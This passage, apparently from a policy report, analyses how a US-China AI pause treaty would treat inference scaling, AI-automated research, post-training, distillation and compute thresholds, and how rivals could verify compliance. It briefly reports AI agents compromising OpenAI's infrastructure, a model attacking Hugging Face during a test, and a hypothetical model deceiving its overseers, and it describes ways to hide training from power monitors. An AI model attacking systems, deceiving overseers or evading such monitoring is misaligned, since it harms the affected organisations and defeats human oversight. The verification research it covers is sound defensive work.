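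To reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 25. But these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within the range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated earlier.

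The figure of 1.4 also matches Ord's rule almost exactly, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. The disagreement is therefore about how far a developer can keep trading training for inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores leveled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. If that holds generally, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could gain something from inference but could not match a 10^27 model. However, newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they also kept improving up to a higher number of tokens.

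Two open models from OpenAI fall on either side of the draft treaty's ceiling. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the draft would have allowed it with approval. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much and would have been illegal. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks.

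The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests. If the pattern is real, extra inference is a poor replacement for training when it comes to the difficult tasks that would worry a rival most. However, the analysis draws each model's line through only two points, the model's low and high settings for reasoning effort.

The exchange rate of 1.4 also comes from only one score on one test. It counts tokens rather than FLOP, although larger models use more computation per token. If the 10^25 models used three times as many parameters per token as the 10^24 models, the smaller ones would have needed 14 times as many tokens but only about five times as many FLOP. Replacing training with inference would then take considerably less computation than Ruiloba Portilla suggests.

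The plateaus are uncertain too. Most of the curves join results from different models instead of following one model as it gets more tokens, so models that write at length without reasoning well could make a curve flatten early. Every curve must also flatten eventually because no model can score above 100 percent. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse and lean toward science and other subjects with checkable answers. The analysis also leaves out making repeated attempts and selecting among them, which may be the best way to use very large amounts of inference on problems with checkable answers.

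Inference is also becoming much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at a given level of performance falls by a median of 73-fold a year across several levels. An average weighted toward the closest-fitting trends is 32,000-fold, but it drops to 27-fold without one level that OpenAI's expensive o1 model distorts.

If inference prices fell 73-fold a year, then after about nine months 25 times the usual amount of inference would cost no more than the usual amount does today. It would probably take longer during a pause, because part of the estimated fall comes from new models that match older ones at lower cost, and a pause would restrict their training. The estimate includes this effect because it follows the cheapest model at each level of performance. It is also based on prices, which depend on competition and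 profit margins as well as computation. Cheaper inference would still help any developer that trains models on other models' outputs.

### Inference spent on AI research

A laboratory can also use its models to do AI research. An agent proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs a small experiment, studies the result and decides what to try next. Only the experiment involves training, and it can stay below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. If the method works, the laboratory can use it to train a better model within the legal limit, and that model can do the next round of research. Permitted use of existing models would therefore feed algorithmic progress, and models might keep improving during the pause.

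The draft's separate restrictions on research would apply here, but they would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, and points out that rules aimed at people would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

AI systems already do a significant part of this work. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

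OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI says it has achieved its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

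Direct comparisons with researchers are rarer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in one experiment, with 800 hours of work and about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step was at least as good as the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These results come from Anthropic itself, and a problem with a clear score suits agents better than most research does.

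METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how much faster its models were improving, which none of these figures measures. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

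In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic was also uncertain about the size of the speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public report in August put it below a factor of 2. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 but considered a higher figure plausible. If a developer with full access to its own data can't tell whether the speed-up exceeds 2, a rival government would find it very hard to judge from outside.

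A doubled pace would make the treaty's limits outdated sooner. If the middle rate of algorithmic progress doubled, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall to the draft's ceiling in six months instead of a year. But METR's estimate doesn't transfer directly to a pause, because it covers all sources of improvement, including the large training runs that a pause would stop.

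### Whether compute for experiments would limit the loop

Agents can add a great deal of research labor, but the laboratory still needs chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If agents increase labor tenfold and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If a pause cut research compute to a tenth, labor would have to grow 6.6-fold to keep the original pace.

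A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that when this extra compute is counted separately, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute researchers use to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, limiting research compute would slow AI-driven research considerably.

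Researchers disagree about how strong the limit would be. Tadepalli's formula assumes that more labor can always make up for missing compute, though the amount needed keeps growing. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, extra labor achieves almost nothing without more chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

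Experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Some saw AI's use in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

A pause that stopped only large training runs could make experiments easier, because it would free the chips those runs had used. OpenAI saw a similar shift in August 2026, after it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but greater use for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

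That was one week at one company, but laboratories in a pause would have the same reason to keep expensive chips in use. If a laboratory doubled its research compute by using chips that had been used for training, its progress would be 37 percent faster under Tadepalli's formula, even without additional labor. It could also use some of those chips to run more agents. Negotiators who wanted to slow algorithmic progress would therefore have to decide what happens to the chips as well as which training runs must stop.

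### When inference can remain unrestricted

Barnett's case for leaving inference unrestricted depends on no existing model being "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers any system that could cause harm directly, help develop harmful systems, or be modified to do either. If such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference to detect prohibited work or confirm that chips ran only approved models. Barnett warns that this could be prohibitively difficult.

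The controls would have to extend to clusters far too small for frontier training. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored have enough memory to hold the parameters of a leading open model. If the model used 50 billion parameters per token and the chips ran at 10 percent of peak speed, they could generate about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for 300 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Limited memory would probably reduce the number of agents to dozens, and any experiments would compete with them for chips. More optimistically, Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference scaling may need so much compute that they are feasible only in large, monitored data centers.

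The strongest models of late 2026 may no longer meet Barnett's condition. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In September, it said preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

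The condition about helping to develop dangerous systems is the hardest to satisfy. If METR's estimates are roughly right, AI is responsible for most of a doubling in one leading laboratory's pace of improvement, which is substantial help in the ordinary sense. But the resulting models may not be capable of catastrophic harm, and people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could produce a catastrophically dangerous successor on its own.

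The condition is even stricter because models can be modified during the pause. The draft would allow some post-training of existing models and set no numerical limit on improvements to the software that turns them into agents. A model that seemed safe to leave unrestricted when the pause began might therefore be good at AI research a year later.

Older and smaller models still appear to meet Barnett's condition, but unrestricted use of the strongest models for AI research is hard to reconcile with it. A pause that began now could let companies keep serving ordinary customers with the strongest models while prohibiting their use to develop more capable AI. That distinction would be difficult to apply, because the same coding agent can repair a bank's payment system and improve a training program.

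## How draft agreements and laws classify these activities

A pause agreement would have to define distinctions like this one in terms that both sides interpret the same way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues attempts this in more detail than most proposals, with caps on training, a list of approved techniques and separate rules on research. Its wording still leaves room for dispute over many gray-zone activities.

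### What counts as training in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't avoid the limits by renaming the work.

The draft defines post-training more broadly than engineers do, as any training after a model's pre-training or any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. If a company had already used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a base model and wanted to continue with more of the same kind of text, engineers would call this further pre-training. The draft treats it as post-training, so the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and expected many of them to have public weights. They reasoned that governments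 couldn't stop people from using such models but could stop them from making large modifications.

The draft also counts lower-precision arithmetic as the higher of two figures, the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent. A developer therefore cannot count an 8-bit operation as half an operation on the grounds that an H100 performs it about twice as fast as a 16-bit one. Lower precision still saves time. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week with 8-bit arithmetic, half the time they would need with 16-bit arithmetic.

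No clause deals specifically with distillation, so training the student model is subject to the same limits as any other training run. The limits don't cover longer reasoning, repeated attempts or better agent software, which don't change a model's parameters.

### Approved techniques and restricted research

For any run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list maintained by an international technical body. A state that had secretly found a better training method so couldn't use it openly in a larger run, and an unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest illegal research. Smaller runs wouldn't have to follow the list, which means only the research rules would cover most of the experiments behind algorithmic progress.

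Those rules restrict work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Examples include training methods for general-purpose AI that significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute needed, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The technical body's research division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. States could not conduct, fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general cognitive abilities.

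The classification depends largely on how the words "significantly" and "dramatically" are read. A researcher could reasonably say that none of the small changes Gundlach and colleagues tested was dramatic on its own, although together they made a model several times more efficient.

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has its own version of the treaty, with a broader article on research. The article restricts even minor improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if they would increase capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". It has no general exception for particular applications, and it also covers training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Restricted research is either controlled or banned.

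The broader clause would give a rival fewer excuses for continuing to improve its methods. It would also cover far more harmless work, perhaps including a technique that only made an existing chatbot cheaper to run. Neither version gives researchers a reliable way to tell whether a particular experiment is legal. In an online discussion of the Scher draft, one of its authors acknowledged that the team had no good answers yet about the details of the article on research, and thought that working them out would likely be the next big project.

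### Questions the wording leaves open

The draft doesn't specify whether rollouts count toward a reinforcement-learning run, but the better reading is that they do. The definition covers the whole process that optimizes the parameters, and it lists "iterative self-play", the method used to train AlphaGo Zero. It would be odd to include self-play but exclude the games, which are the rollouts. A developer could still try to classify separately generated rollouts as inference.

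No clause adds successive runs together, either. The definition mentions large hyperparameter searches, which consist of many short runs with different settings, and curriculum training, which proceeds in stages. A rival could cite both as evidence that related runs form a single process. The developer could answer that it had finished a model, released it and later begun a new project. The text prohibits owners from splitting up chip clusters or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring, but it has no equivalent rule for splitting up training.

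For distillation, the draft does not count the computation used to train the teacher, and it does not explicitly count the computation used to produce the teacher's answers. If the student's training used more than 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could see the training data, would probably recognize millions of answers from another model, and could withhold approval. The draft also includes "data generation" in its definition of methods used to create frontier models, so the technical body could leave some forms of distillation off the approved list. None of these checks would affect a student trained with less than 10^22 FLOP.

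Developers can add parameters to a trained model and then train the enlarged version, which takes less compute than starting from scratch. The draft gives no way to decide whether the result is a new model, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, or still the old one, with a limit ten times lower. A developer with a strong older model would have good reason to call the enlarged version new.

The draft's commentary and definitions conflict on inference. The commentary calls for prohibiting algorithmic progress, including advances in inference algorithms. But the definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". The research article doesn't use that defined term, although the book's version does, and the article's examples mention only training methods and chips. The examples aren't exhaustive, so the research division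 could still decide that a new inference method materially advances toward superintelligence.

The most natural reading is that anyone may use existing methods to get better performance from a model, but it is unclear whether they may research new ones. A rival that developed much better agent software during the pause could cite the definition in its defense, and its accuser could cite the commentary. Scher and colleagues expect such improvements. Because a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better, they want the technical body to track these improvements and adjust the treaty's limits if necessary.

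### Thresholds in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared proposed agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four set numerical limits on compute: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Type of limit | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
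|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Ban on post-training above | 10^23 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Monitoring or license for training above | 10^22 FLOP | None | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Ban on computing speed above | None | None | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Monitoring or license for computing speed above | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | None | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

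The ceilings for training differ by a factor of 1,000. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would mainly limit future growth. The largest known runs have probably only recently passed 10^26 FLOP, so a developer with a license could keep training models at today's scale.

Only Scher and colleagues set a separate FLOP threshold for post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a license for modifications of any size that increase a model's capabilities. That could cover a small but effective round of reinforcement learning that falls below a FLOP threshold, but the two sides would have to agree on how to measure the increase in capabilities.

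The limits on computing speed matter most for inference. A cap on training FLOP covers only the operations in a training run, so a finished model can generate tokens for years without counting toward it, whereas a cap on FLOP/s applies to the hardware whatever it is doing. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s equals about 10,000 H100s. Running at 10 percent of that speed, with a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, it could produce ten million tokens a second. That is enough for 200,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, and the cap would prevent the owner from running more on the same cluster.

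A speed cap doesn't limit how long those agents work, so one could spend a month on a single problem. A developer could run more agents by using several clusters, unless the rules treated the clusters as one. The cap would also slow training. At half of peak speed, a cluster at the limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues would need more than six years to reach their ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach the same total in less than eight months.

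The 16-H100 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues has no such effect on inference, because it determines only which clusters need monitoring.

### How current laws count compute

Several laws already use compute thresholds to decide which developers must test and report on their models, but not to ban training. An error in counting compute would matter more in a reciprocal pause, where it could lead to an accusation of defection rather than missing paperwork. Negotiators would still have reason to borrow from these laws, because companies already keep the necessary records.

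The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point to a recital under which this total includes compute used for all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The draft treaty leaves open whether later stages of training and the generation of training data count toward the total. The Act doesn't count the inference compute that customers use after release.

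The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for stricter regulation based on its capabilities, but Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice because it gives officials a clear cutoff.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a different rule for companies that modify another company's model. The modifying company generally takes on a model provider's obligations if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This spares the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to open models. The same threshold would be far too lenient for a pause, because for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is more than 300 times the draft treaty's cap on post-training.

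California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing its work into stages.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further on distillation. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the compute for this cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The legislature then replaced the definition with one modeled on California's and dropped the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March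 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

Even the original cost-based clause would have missed most distillation. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent of peak speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model probably took less than a thousandth of that compute to train. The clause would have covered large companies making smaller versions of their own models, but not a rival cheaply copying particular skills.

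### Proposed rules for closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways to stop developers from getting around compute thresholds. Their proposals for the United States concern President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, but their rules for counting compute could apply elsewhere.

One proposal would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original training compute, in one run or in total. The figure is based on how pre-training loss falls as compute grows. Loss varies randomly by about 1 percent between runs, so the proposal treats a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. In its formula, loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is compute. A 2 percent fall therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4 percent more, which the proposal rounds up to 15.

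The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as efficiently as more pre-training would, but reinforcement learning can be much more efficient. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75 percent as much compute as pre-training, so the 15 percent rule would not have covered one of the clearest examples of a capability gain from post-training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning bring large gains with less than 1 percent of the original compute.

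Rules based on a share of the original compute also become more lenient as the base model gets larger. The table compares them with the draft treaty's fixed cap for a model the size of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen base model and for one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Post-training allowed or left uncounted, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP model | The same, 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's cap | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
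| 15 percent rule | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| One-third rule in the EU guidelines | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

A percentage rule works against the purpose of a pause because it gives the largest allowance to the owners of the strongest base models, which tend to gain the most from reinforcement learning.

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested two rules. One would apply a law's obligations to every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, because some students perform as well as models trained with up to ten times as much compute. Under the draft treaty, the second rule would lower the ceiling for a new student model from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The tenfold adjustment is simple, but the benefit of distillation varies widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one student that used 50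 times less compute than its teacher.

They proposed similar discounts for models grown from smaller ones. Studies of this technique report compute savings of 20 to 76 percent, so a regulator might lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24, or a cautious one to about 2 × 10^24. A discount would reduce the advantage of calling an enlarged model new, but inspectors would still need to know how the developer had made it.

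Their most ambitious proposal would count unusually heavy inference as additional training compute. They estimated that ordinary use of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP takes about 10^11 FLOP, and that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about 100 times as much training compute. If a developer ran the model with 10^14 FLOP, the law would treat it as a 10^26 FLOP model. The same model could then be legal for one customer and illegal for another, depending on how long each ran it. Regulators could apply the rule to a company's standard settings, but applying it to an open model running on private machines would be much harder.

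### Four ways to draw the line

An agreement can define prohibited work by its compute use, technique, resulting capability, or purpose. To see how these differ, suppose a company finds that its programming agent often leaves security holes in the code it writes. The company trains the model with reinforcement learning on 50,000 programming tasks, rewarding programs that pass their tests and contain no known security flaws. The run takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Afterwards, the share of programs with security holes falls from 12 to 3 percent, but the share of a set of hard programming problems that the model solves also rises from 50 to 58 percent.

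The draft treaty's compute limits allow the run with approval, because it uses half the compute permitted for post-training. The developer can predict this figure before starting, and an inspector can check it if both sides agree on what to count. But a run that used the same amount of compute entirely to make the model a better AI researcher would also be under the limit.

A rule about techniques would probably allow the run too, because reinforcement learning with automatic tests is standard practice and so a strong candidate for the approved list. If the company had invented a better way to combine the two rewards, it would have to wait for permission or use an older method. Such lists can slow the spread of new methods, but they can't separate a security fix from a capability upgrade when both use the same familiar technique.

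The run would violate a strict capability rule because the model became better at programming. Negotiators could allow a margin, such as five percentage points, but compliance would then depend on which test was used and how long the model reasoned about each problem. The company also wouldn't know whether it had complied until training was finished. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The advantage of a capability rule is that it can cover gains from any source, including distillation and better agent software.

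A rule based on purpose would permit the run because the company was trying to fix a security problem. The company's internal records might honestly describe the work that way, even if the better programming scores were just as welcome for sales. Safety research can also make models more commercially useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research and became one of the main ways to turn language models into useful products.

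Purpose is also the hardest of the four to prove. The draft treaty avoids this difficulty in the worst cases by presuming that any unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors who found a secret run of 10^25 FLOP wouldn't have to show what its developers intended.

No single approach handles the example well, but a combination could. Whether a run needs permission could depend on how much compute it uses, and whether it receives permission could depend on its stated purpose. Tests before and after the run would then show whether the company could release the result. If the model's programming ability rose by more than an agreed margin, the company would have to keep the old model in service and try again with less programming practice.

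The draft already contains most of these steps. Inspectors approve larger runs in advance, and the technical body can obtain copies of the model during and after training and test them. It can also stop a run that shows "worrisome" capabilities or behavior. The draft has no rule for an ordinary improvement that worries only one side.

### Whether limits on post-training would prevent safety repairs

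A cap on post-training could stop developers from fixing a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people already use. Developers often respond to such faults with more training, for example to make the model refuse a kind of request that criminals have learned to disguise.

Most repairs of this kind would fit well within the draft's limits. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP allows supervised fine-tuning on about 17 billion tokens, or eight million examples of 2,000 tokens each. The same amount of compute allows roughly 900,000 reinforcement learning rollouts of 14,000 tokens each. Neither would require approval. Developers can also respond without retraining the model, by filtering requests, removing its access to certain tools or withdrawing it from service.

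The objection is stronger for deeper problems. A developer that discovered its model was deceiving its overseers might need to repeat much of its post-training, which at the leading companies probably takes far more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft lets the technical body make exceptions for "safety evaluations", medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe. These exceptions can permit supervised runs above the usual ceiling or create a presumption of approval for smaller ones. But an evaluation tests a model, usually without changing it, so safety training would have to qualify as another activity the director-general considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto the exception.

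Delay could be as serious as refusal, because a larger repair would have to wait for inspectors from both countries. The book's version treats 30 days without a response as approval, although officials can extend the period. Exceptions require a two-thirds vote of the governing council. A month is a long time to wait if people are using a popular model to break into computer networks. The Scher draft lets the director-general change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, when inaction would pose a security risk. The drafters probably had lower thresholds in mind, but the wording would also allow a temporary increase for an urgent repair.

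A broad safety exemption would also leave some cases unclear, as the programming example shows. A narrower one could require the developer to name the fault in advance, submit the training data and show afterwards that the model had not improved much at anything else. Exempting the repair from any cumulative limit on post-training would also help. Otherwise, a company that had used up its allowance on new features would have to ask a rival for permission to make its product safer.

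### A pause defined by activity

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work without using a FLOP threshold. Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026) reports that the company stopped inference jobs on its research cluster that might execute code, after a model in a July safety test carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

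By the time OpenAI announced the halt on August 18, some of the work had resumed. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold until the company could confirm that its safeguards worked. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behavior and gather evidence about their alignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected new models soon but said that the slowdown would affect later releases.

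OpenAI's restrictions depended on the activity, the model and the purpose. It stopped one kind of training on certain models but allowed smaller runs of the same kind for safety research. It also restricted some inference, which the draft treaty would not restrict, because the immediate danger came from what a model might do while running. A FLOP limit would have addressed that danger poorly, since a model can attack another company's computers during a test that changes no parameters.

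The same flexibility would cause trouble between rivals. Users quoted in 刘's article complained that outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met its safety conditions, and some suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI could decide for itself which smaller runs were consistent with the halt, but a rival that had stopped training in return would want to know how small those runs were and what the models had learned from them.

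## What each side could observe

To check a halt like OpenAI's, a rival would need its own evidence. AI work leaves traces in the chips and the power they draw, the traffic between chips, the code and data, the people involved and the resulting models. How much of this a rival could see would depend mainly on whether it had inspectors inside the other side's data centers.

### The traces of each activity

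Small-scale algorithmic research leaves the least physical evidence. Many experiments fit on one server with eight H100s, which draws about as much power as a home car charger, and the traffic between the chips stays inside the machine. Researchers and the code, notes and experiment logs they keep are better sources of evidence. Scher estimates that the people who matter for frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to keep track of. A secret project wouldn't publish its results, so the only public sign might be a better model months later.

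Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning usually need more chips, and the chips that update the parameters exchange large amounts of data at every step. The work also leaves behind training code, collections of tasks, scoring programs and saved copies of the model. The clearest evidence is a change in the parameters, which inspectors could detect by comparing a hash of each model with one recorded when the pause began. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file does. An outsider would see only that a newly released model answers differently.

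Distillation looks like any other fine-tuning to someone watching the chips, and it may be over within hours. The training data is more revealing, because it contains thousands or millions of the teacher's answers. If the teacher is a rival's commercial model, the rival has a record of every request, which is how Anthropic came to make its accusations, but distilling an open model leaves no such record.

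Inference scaling uses the same chips and software as serving ordinary customers. An inspector could count the tokens and read the requests. Customers might notice that a service has become slower or uses more tokens, but they would see no sign of a laboratory spending a month of computing on a private problem.

The table roughly ranks work at declared sites by visibility, with 1 the most visible. Without inspectors, the second and third kinds of work are about equally visible.

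| Activity | With inspectors | Without inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1: changed parameters, training code and tasks | 2: a changed model, if the developer releases it |
| Distillation | 2: the teacher's answers in the training data | 1: account records, but only if the rival sells the teacher |
| Inference scaling | 3: the amount is easy to count, the purpose harder to establish | 3: slower or longer answers in a public service |
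| Small-scale algorithmic research | 4: code, experiment logs and interviews | 4: informants, intelligence and occasional publications |

### What a rival can see from outside

Without inspectors, a state would probably begin with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such images still reveal most data centers with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a site that large draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment could be that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, nothing distinguishes the site. One image classifier detected all the data centers above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

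Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state conceals its sites. However, their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Ownership records also help, because they link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million unaccounted for.

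These limits matter more for gray-zone work than for large training runs. At the speeds given earlier, 1,000 H100s could complete the draft treaty's largest permitted post-training run in 3 to 12 days, and satellites would probably miss the site that housed them. Even if a site is found, a photograph shows roughly how many chips the building could hold, but not whether they are used for training or inference, because the traffic that would distinguish the two stays inside.

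### Telling training from inference

In a declared data center, monitors could look for the pattern of chip activity that training produces. Each chip, or group of chips, processes different examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine these results, known as gradients, before the next step. A large cluster therefore alternates between heavy calculation and communication, often about once a second. During inference, separate groups of chips handle requests that arrive and finish at different times, so the cluster as a whole has no steady rhythm.

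In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data center's electricity supply could pick up the rhythm of training. In simulations without concealment, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective of eight forms of concealment, it detected at least 87 percent of runs over a full day. In small training tests, that form of concealment multiplied the compute needed by 1.9 to 3.7.

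The method looks for a regular schedule, so other work on a similar schedule can cause a false detection. It is also designed to find one dominant run. The simulated data center always uses about a tenth of its AI power for small training and fine-tuning jobs, so a modest round of fine-tuning would be part of the background.

A sensor on each chip can detect smaller jobs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip while it was idle or running inference. A statistical model fitted to these recordings of permitted work then flagged anything that differed from them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training mixed into a day of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in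 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is a strong result, but it comes from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters. The method also needs an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. Earlier studies instead trained classifiers on examples of both training and inference. The classifiers reached 97 to 98 percent accuracy, but did much worse on some kinds of disguised training they had not seen.

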